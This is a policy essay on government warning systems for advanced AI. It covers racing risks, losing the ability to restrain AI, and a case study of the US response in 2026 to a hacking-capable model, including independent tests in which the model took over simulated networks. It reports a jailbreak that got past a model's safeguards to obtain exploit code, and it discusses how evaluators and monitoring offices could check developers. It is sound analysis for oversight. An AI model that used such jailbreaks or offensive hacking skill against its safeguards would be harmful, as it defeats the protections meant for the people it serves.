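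Miles Brundage, who wrote another of the essays, thinks speed is the danger. Companies in a race cut corners on safety. Brundage points out that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies once held some models back for months. Three leading companies have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also see serious risks in an all-out race driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

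Suppose, for illustration, that the pre-AGI zone carries a 2 percent chance of a serious crisis each year. The chance of at least one crisis is then about 33 percent over 20 years (1 − 0.98²⁰) and about 10 percent over 5 years. But if racing to get through the zone in 5 years raised the yearly chance to 8 percent, the total would be about 34 percent, no better than taking 20 years. Kreps therefore has to show that going faster doesn't make each year much more dangerous, and Brundage gives reasons to think it does.

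Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away and that governments and rival companies could observe one another's progress reasonably well. Both assumptions look doubtful in December 2026. Several prominent forecasts put AGI within a few years, and companies keep their strongest models to themselves for months. Faster progress in secret would leave governments just as confused, with less time to recover from a mistake. Kreps's case for openness is stronger than the rest of the argument, and a government can require companies to disclose more without asking them to hurry.

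### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Delay does further harm if it removes the option a government is still considering. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks whether governments that eventually wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper starts from a demanding form of restraint, in which countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would help people get around the limit. They would also inspect one another, since none would hold back for long if it thought its rivals were cheating.

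Each part of this plan could become impossible before anyone tried to use it. Barnett identifies 15 ways this might happen, in four groups.

| What governments would lose | How they could lose it | Whether they could get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Track of the chips | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, chip factories in more countries | With difficulty |
| A training limit that works | Developers split training across many small sites, or find methods that need much less computing power | With difficulty for split training; almost impossible for better methods |
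| A world without a catastrophically dangerous model | A company trains one, and someone may then steal or release it | Almost impossible |
| Political support | People and businesses come to depend on AI, companies lobby, rivals refuse inspections | With difficulty for dependence; possible for the others |

These losses would make one another worse. As training methods improve, training a dangerous model takes fewer chips, so inspectors have to find and monitor smaller sites. Closer monitoring costs more and intrudes further on military and commercial secrets, which makes countries less willing to accept it. If AI takes over the research, tracking human researchers no longer does much to slow these improvements.

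The largest change comes when somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, even if nobody outside the company can use it. Governments then have to watch any small group of chips that could run the model, as well as the huge sites that can train one. Deleting the model would not reverse this change, because training normally leaves many copies on different machines and the files are easy to move. Those of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a government deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a rival.

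Nobody knows in advance where these points of no return are. Barnett notes that researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. A government therefore doesn't know how long it has to respond, and might discover that it has missed the deadline only when it tries to act.

Barnett therefore advises governments to prepare before they have clear signs of danger. The recommended steps are to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor how the chips are used, require companies to report their models' capabilities, and start talks between the United States and China. Barnett does not go as far as recommending a halt to AI development.

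The case is weaker for governments with more modest aims. Barnett concedes that monitoring every large training run may matter little to a government that relies on legal liability or company reports. An unknown deadline also can't justify every early measure, because people could make the same argument about almost any danger. The cost-loss rule still applies, and the proposals differ widely in cost. Requiring companies to report what their models can do is fairly cheap and would help officials decide whether they need the other measures. Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power instead, which would impose a cost on many businesses that pose no danger.

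Even so, some preparations only help if they are made before the alarm. In early February 2020, days after declaring COVID-19 an international emergency, the WHO warned that face masks and protective suits would take four to six months to arrive. A country that ordered them immediately after the declaration might still have been waiting in June.

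## How governments responded to Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. By the end of June the US government had signed testing agreements with three more AI companies, President Trump had issued an order on early access to new models, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two successors to Mythos Preview and then relented. Most of these steps have public dates, so we can measure how long each stage of the response took. Mythos Preview was a fairly easy test for a government, because Anthropic wanted to give the warning and outsiders can check hacking ability more quickly than most other abilities.

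### From internal use to a public warning

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Early signs during training had worried the company, so it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

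The public first heard of the model in late March, when a misconfigured website exposed a draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic briefed senior US officials before the launch, including staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Published accounts do not date these briefings, but officials knew of the model within 42 days of Anthropic's staff starting to use it.

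On 7 April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The main protective measure was therefore under way before any government had taken one.

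No US law required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview, and the company says its own safety policy did not either. If Anthropic had released the model like an ordinary product, attackers and defenders would have received it on the same day.

Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. A judge blocked these measures in March while the case continued.

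Even so, some of Anthropic's critics believed the warning. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, had often accused the company of scaremongering but called this danger "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" but still thought people were right to worry about the implications.

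### What independent testers found

Britain could check Anthropic's claims quickly because AISI had early access to the model and, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes, had been running the same hacking tests since 2023. AISI had published its first results by 17 April.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had done so before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

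The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation focused on industrial systems.

AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still have at least six of their nine combined successes about 18 percent of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation. A government that tests a model only once may be judging a version that the company has already improved.

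The AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen AI's hacking ability accelerate before April. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview also completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so these tests could no longer measure how far ahead it was.

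Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an 11 June review of the public evidence, examined the two skills separately. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Extrapolating that trend would have put a model this good at exploitation around November 2026.

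Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview. Epoch attributed this claim partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to nearly saturated benchmarks. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited data-transfer software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than in finding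 flaws.

Anthropic's warning was accurate about exploiting flaws but possibly overstated about finding them. If older models were already good at finding flaws, governments could have paid for a large search before Mythos Preview existed. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026.

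### Eight weeks to a presidential order

The warning had reached the top of the US government by 17 April, when White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was preparing to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The same day, the European Commission said it had also been talking to Anthropic, including about models not yet available in Europe.

In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. An official explained that people might misuse the model and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing it down for the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects sensitive US networks, was already using the model.

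About five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding roughly 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If the White House's objection caused the delay, it kept the model from some who might have misused it, but also from organisations that had flaws to fix.

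On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. The companies may give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, which helps testers find a model's most dangerous capabilities. CAISI had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it had since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities.

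That day Politico also reported that the administration was circulating a 16-page draft order, which included a review of the most capable models before release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said such models should have to be "proven safe", like a drug. By that evening Wiles had distanced the White House from the idea (Bailey, 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*). Trump pulled one version of the order amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

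Trump signed the final version on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains two sets of measures, the first of which concerns defence. Within 30 days, CISA was to issue new security instructions to civilian agencies, and the Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes.

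The second concerns new models. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

The 30 days are counted back from when a company shares a model with partners, so they never start for a model that a company keeps for its own research. Even for a model that is shared, such as Mythos Preview, the period could be hard to fit in. If Anthropic's partners received it on 17 March, three weeks before the announcement, 30 days of government access would have had to begin on 15 February, nine days before Anthropic's own staff started using the model widely. Anthropic would have had to make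 its partners wait or give the government less time.

The threshold also covers only hacking, the one dangerous ability the government had learned about when it built the new scheme. A model that could automate AI research or help someone design a pathogen could stay below the threshold, though CAISI might still test it under separate agreements.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and long before the voluntary scheme was due. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

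At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

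The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no unusual danger, because all eight other models the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in concluding this, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that a coalition of leading security experts made the same argument.

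A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so officials may have tried a milder measure before imposing the controls.

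On the public evidence, the export controls look like a response to a false alarm. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can resist every jailbreak. If so, both safe and dangerous models have jailbreaks, and finding one should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. A jailbreak that lets people do something they could not do with any other available tool would be much stronger evidence of danger.

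Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale that starts from this distinction. The scale also covers how many kinds of attack a jailbreak makes possible, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could learn the technique. Officials had no such agreed scale on 12 June.

They did have other evidence, because the US government and AISI had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. CAISI later examined the original safeguards and an improved set and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The improved set blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests.

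The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. The original directive also seems to have shut out AISI's British testers, so a US measure meant to improve security could have stopped an ally from checking the same model.

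Commerce could act three days after the launch because it probably used a power it already had. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Commerce had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are a poor tool for correcting a fault in its safeguards.

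After the episode, companies' voluntary cooperation with the government also came closer to regulation. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although Trump's order disclaims one.

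### How long each stage took

For the June order, the table shows the four delays described at the start. The first two figures are upper limits, because officials may have known about the model before 7 April and AISI published its results some time before 17 April.

| Stage | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 24 February: Anthropic's staff start using the model widely | 7 April: officials have received briefings | Up to 42 |
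| Interpretation | 7 April | 17 April: AISI has published its tests and the White House is preparing to meet Amodei | Up to 10 |
| Decision | 17 April | 2 June: Trump signs the order | 46 |
| Implementation | 2 June | 1 August: deadline for the voluntary scheme | 60 |
| Total | | | 158 |

The total is just over five months, compared with 21 months in the invented example of a government without a plan. It is shorter partly because Trump chose a measure that needed no new law and imposed no duty on companies, and partly because the last figure is a deadline. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the scheme, so outsiders could not easily judge how well it worked.

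Whether five months was fast enough depends on what the government was trying to achieve. By 8 May, 31 days after Anthropic's announcement and well before Trump signed the order, OpenAI had released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with similar skills. The scheme was too late for the first general release of a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, which came out 53 days before the scheme was due, so officials used export controls instead.

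Defenders may have had more time before criminals could use such a model freely. In April, the security executive Alex Stamos expected models that anyone can download to match the leading ones at finding flaws in about six months, around October. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected Chinese models of this kind to take a year to 18 months or more to reach Mythos Preview's abilities. On either estimate, the order's 30-day security measures could still help if agencies carried them out on time, but hospitals and water companies would then have to install the repairs themselves.

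### Whether Washington was prepared

Bailey argues that the capability jump caught the administration "flat-footed", partly through its own fault. The administration had revoked President Biden's order on AI, under which CAISI's forerunner had begun developing the kind of testing that officials wanted in May 2026. It had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bailey thinks a company can hardly give the government a clear picture of what is coming while the government treats it like a foreign adversary.

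Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (24 April 2026) praised Anthropic for withholding the model, briefing the government and helping companies repair their software. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview before announcing it, though perhaps not before the leak in late March. Anthropic also says it spent the ten weeks to 30 June working closely with several parts of the government on the approach behind the June order, so this work began about two weeks after the announcement. Most governments took longer than that to begin a comprehensive response to Covid-19 after the alarm of 30 January 2020.

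Anthropic briefed CISA and CAISI despite the supply-chain label, and the NSA had access to the model, so the label does not seem to have kept the warning from reaching the government. It may have slowed the government's evaluation and use of the model. Anthropic offered to help the government evaluate it, but on the day of the launch Platformer could not tell whether officials were accepting the offer. In late April the White House was still working on a way for agencies to get around the label and use Mythos Preview.

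Bailey is more persuasive about the lack of preparation. When the warning arrived, the US government had no threshold for dangerous hacking ability, no settled view on whether to review models before release, and no agreed way of judging a jailbreak. It spent May arguing in public about pre-release review. Given the models of 2025 and AISI's estimates, the government could have predicted that models would get better at hacking, though the size of the jump was hard to predict. Players in RAND's exercises had been similarly unprepared, with no plan and no way to check technical claims for themselves.

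On Ikani's three dimensions, the warning probably nearly succeeded in analysis and process. Anthropic described the exploitation ability accurately, AISI confirmed much of it within ten days, and the news reached the White House. The political response was more mixed. Officials took the danger seriously but disagreed about what to do, and they reversed themselves twice, over drug-style review in May and export controls in June.

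Much of this success depended on Anthropic. It found the ability, chose to disclose it, delayed general release and organised the first defence. Another company might have kept the model secret to stay ahead of its competitors, or released it quickly to earn money. OpenAI gave a similar warning about Astra in August. These voluntary warnings are encouraging, but both companies stood to gain from a reputation for powerful models and responsible conduct. A company that would only lose money by giving a warning has less reason to give one. Bills before Congress would reduce the reliance on companies' goodwill.

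### The dispute over cryptography

A second case followed in early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematical methods that protect payments, messages and state secrets. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

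The companies replied publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The government moved faster than it had over Mythos Preview in one important respect. The NSA made a specific request while the details were still secret, whereas in the spring the first new federal measures came four weeks after a public announcement. One likely reason is that the NSA employs many cryptographers. An attack on a code is mathematics, so an expert can check it without access to the model that found it, much as chemists in 1949 could analyse bomb debris without visiting the test site. Nobody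 had to design a new test or wait for a company's permission to run one.

A quick response can still be a poor one. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to control such research for reasons besides public safety. Banks and software companies also need to know about a weakness before they can replace the affected method, and replacing it can take years. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A foreign laboratory that found the same weaknesses would have no reason to tell Washington.

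## Which warning systems would be believed

Unlike the NSA's cryptographers, most officials cannot check a technical claim about AI themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust whoever makes it. That decision will depend partly on how their government has set up its warning system.

### What makes a warning credible

Six features would give officials good reason to believe a warning about AI.

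1. Access to the evidence. People who have seen only a company's summary of its tests can do little more than repeat it.
2. Independence from developers and from the officials who receive the warning. A developer's employee may want to play down a danger, and a minister's subordinate may not want to bring bad news.
3. A record of past judgements. Officials can then see how often earlier warnings from the same people were right.
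4. Thresholds fixed beforehand. Otherwise people will argue about what counts as dangerous when they already know who stands to lose.
5. A direct route to a decision-maker. Each person who passes on a warning can delay it, soften it or stop it.
6. Protection for those who raise false alarms. Most honest warnings of unlikely events turn out to be false, and people who are punished for them will stop giving them.

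Independence is hard to achieve because developers hold most of the evidence. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, observes that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also want the work of checking forecasts to be spread across universities, governments and charities, so that it continues if one institution drops out.

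Because transformative AI will arrive at most once, a warning office would have to build its track record on smaller predictions, such as whether any model will pass a particular hacking test next quarter. Suppose the events it rates at 30 percent happen only 10 percent of the time. Out of 20 such forecasts, about 2 would come true instead of 6, and an outsider could usually spot the difference. At one such forecast a month, this check would take less than two years.

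A warning office will raise false alarms even if its probability estimates are perfectly accurate. If it correctly rates three unrelated dangers at 30 percent each, there is about a one in three chance that none of them will happen (0.7³). Officials who fired the staff after three such false alarms would often lose good forecasters.

Since the 1970s, American aviation has protected people who report problems. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator, which could suspend their licences. So NASA, which can't suspend licences, collects the reports, and pilots who report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

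### A government monitoring office

The office that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 would track research papers, test scores, the use of computing power and the spread of AI products. If its staff noticed that AI for attacking computer systems was improving much faster than AI for defending them, they would tell the officials responsible, who could put more money into defence.

The office would see only what an ordinary customer could, because Whittlestone and Clark did not want it to have privileged access to companies' secrets. In 2026 it would have learned of Claude Mythos Preview no earlier than the public did, and it could not have tested the model because Anthropic did not release it.

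CAISI and AISI have better access because several companies let them test models early. AISI has also begun to build a track record. Its estimates of how fast hacking ability was growing were specific enough to check against later models, and they proved too low. But companies grant this access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Officials in RAND's European exercises looked for leverage, and Shamir and colleagues report that public funding and government contracts could provide some.

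CAISI has little independence from the government. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre and that Congress has not written it into law, so a later secretary could presumably close it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a proposal to give it a legal basis, but the Commerce Secretary would still appoint its director. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is a better model. The law guarantees its independence, ministers cannot rewrite its economic forecasts, and it regularly publishes assessments of how accurate its past forecasts were.

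Whittlestone and Clark worried most that governments would set up a measurement office with no connection to policy. They suggested starting with small projects that some department clearly needs. This would give the office an audience, but officials seldom ask for evidence against their own policies. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security before the Mythos announcement. An office that worked only on request might never have studied those concerns, so a measurement office needs the right to choose some of its own subjects.

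A warning system needs enough staff. Jake Taylor, a former White House science official, thinks the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recommends public, standardised tests that other people can interpret. Such tests would help officials judge a warning, but developers could train their models to do well on them.

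### If-then commitments

In 2024 Karnofsky proposed that developers make if-then commitments, which are promises about what they will do if a model gains a particular ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent users from easily getting this help. The developer would test for the ability regularly. If a model had it before the safeguards were ready, the developer would hold the model back or stop developing it until they were.

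People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree to respond if it gains a particular ability, because someone who thinks that ability is decades away gives up little by making the promise.

If-then commitments can shorten the decision delay because the developer has already chosen its response. The developer also has excellent access to the evidence. But it writes the promise, runs the tests and judges the results, and it can change both the condition and the response. Anthropic rewrote a condition in May 2026, after a model had met the old wording of its weapons threshold. A year earlier, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

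A company could instead apply each such change only to models it starts training afterwards. It could then correct a badly designed threshold or safeguard without exempting the model that revealed the mistake, though it would treat that model too cautiously.

Lawmakers could also set the thresholds themselves, but companies will try to influence them. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than a rival bill and would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

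A company's commitment does not oblige a government to do anything, but governments could make promises of their own. For example, a government could promise that if two independent teams showed that a model could take over a well-defended company network, ministers would meet within 48 hours and hospitals would receive emergency help with software updates. Such promises would provide the agreed thresholds that officials asked for in RAND's exercises and leave ministers free to decide on anything more drastic.

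### Experts with a right of alert

The EU AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts that can send the European Commission a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks a model should be in the category with the strictest duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

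The experts must be independent of AI developers, though the Commission selects them. Their formal role also reduces the embarrassment that Yudkowsky described, because raising concerns is part of their job.

The panel's main weakness is its limited access. It has no standing right to test unreleased models. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it has to justify the request, and the facts it needs to do so may be known only to the company. The panel may have no way to investigate a model that the developer never puts on the European market.

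The Commission can also do nothing after an alert. The EU has a stronger procedure for financial risks. The European Systemic Risk Board, set up after the 2008 financial crisis, can issue recommendations to governments and regulators, who must act on them or explain why they have not. If the Commission had to answer each AI alert in writing within, say, two weeks, it could still disagree with the panel but could not quietly ignore it.

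### Evaluators inside the companies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US bills that would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
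| Main sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who examines the models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | No binding federal safety standards |

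The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would link warnings to action most directly. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally or released it, and compare the results with the government's standards. If the model seemed unacceptably dangerous, the Commerce Secretary could block its release. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models improve and to maintain a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

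With evaluators inside Anthropic, the government could have known about Mythos Preview before the company's staff began using it widely, instead of up to 42 days later. Officials would still have had to decide how to respond.

MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private organisations to do the checking. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, defends this approach in a statement published by Capitol Releases, arguing that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and that verifiers who compete with one another and answer for real-world results will work better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counters that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But it adds that a requirement to test every model would be effective only if CAISI has the staff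 and tools to keep up.

The reliability of private auditors depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that normally hired their own pollution auditors. Many auditors falsely reported that factories were within the legal limit. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit.

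The White House has so far left AI companies to hire their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. This resembles Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 prediction that if governments did not learn to measure AI themselves, companies would fund measurement that suited their own commercial interests.

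Government evaluators can lose their independence too. They would work beside the company's staff every day, and some might hope for a job there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each can stay at one site. An AI regulator could set a similar limit, and could also bar evaluators from joining the company for a few years after they leave.

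The SAFE AI Act may also come too late. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in March 2027, they would not start until September 2028.

### A warning staff in the intelligence services

Evaluators in American companies would learn little about a secret model in China. An intelligence service could combine the evaluators' reports with what it knows about foreign developers, and a small staff inside it could be required to argue for unwelcome conclusions.

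The staff would keep a running file of indications, as Grabo advised. Each month they would write a paper making the best case they could that the government was wrong about something important. If ministers assumed that no foreign company could match the leading American models for another year, the staff might collect the evidence that one already had. The paper would go directly to the national security adviser, who would have to reply.

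Governments have tried parts of this before. The United States had a national intelligence officer for warning from the late 1970s until 2011, when it abolished the post. Devil's advocates in Israel did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023. Officials can easily learn to treat compulsory dissent as a ritual, because staff who object to every policy, mistaken or not, give them no reason to change their minds.

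The staff could avoid this by also stating how likely they think their case is to be true. They might argue in one paper that a foreign developer has caught up, but give this a probability of 5 percent. If they raise the figure to 25 percent the next month, the adviser has learned something, even though the argument is the same. These figures would also build up a record.

Such a staff would be well protected, because nobody could blame them for disagreeing. Making them independent of policy would be harder. According to Stan, the US Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated the December deadlines with the AI companies. If the staff warned that those companies were not doing enough, they would be criticising the director's own agreement, so they would need a route to the president or Congress that bypassed the director's office.

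### How the designs compare

| Design | Access to evidence | Independence | Record | Fixed thresholds | Route to a decision | Protection for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring office, such as CAISI or AISI | Fair, but voluntary | Good from developers, weak from ministers | Growing | Few | Through a department | Weak without a guarantee in law |
| Companies' if-then commitments | Excellent | Very weak | Some | Yes, but the company can move them | Direct to the company's leaders, not to ministers | Depends on the employer |
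| EU scientific panel | Weak | Good from developers, fair from the Commission | Little so far | Broad legal tests | Formal, but the Commission need not act | Good |
| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | Excellent | Good from developers if staff rotate, weak from the Commerce Secretary | None yet | Yes, once the government writes its standards | Very short | Unclear |
| Intelligence warning staff | Good abroad, weaker at home | Good from developers, weak from officials | Possible, but mostly secret | Not essential | Short if the law guarantees it | Good |

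No design does well on every criterion, and those with the best access to evidence tend to be closest to the people they might have to criticise. A government could get around this by letting one body gather the evidence and another raise the alarm. Evaluators inside the companies could send their results to the Commerce Department and to an independent panel on the same day. If the department did nothing, the panel could issue an alert that ministers had to answer. Officials would then have to explain away warnings from two bodies instead of one, though both would be relying on the same tests. To justify an expensive measure, the panel would also need to order a separate test, much as the Navy's rainwater samples were used to check the air force's filters in 1949.

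### Warnings that cross borders

A government may not believe another country's warning. In early 2022, France and Germany doubted US warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. An international body might be more persuasive. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Its main task is to write an annual report on the evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report is meant to inform policy without recommending any, and the panel does not cover military uses.

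The panel could help with strategic warning, because ministers who distrust the American or Chinese government may listen to a panel that belongs to neither. It is poorly suited to tactical warning because it cannot demand access to a company's models, and Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members, so the panel may have the least influence in the country with most of the leading developers.

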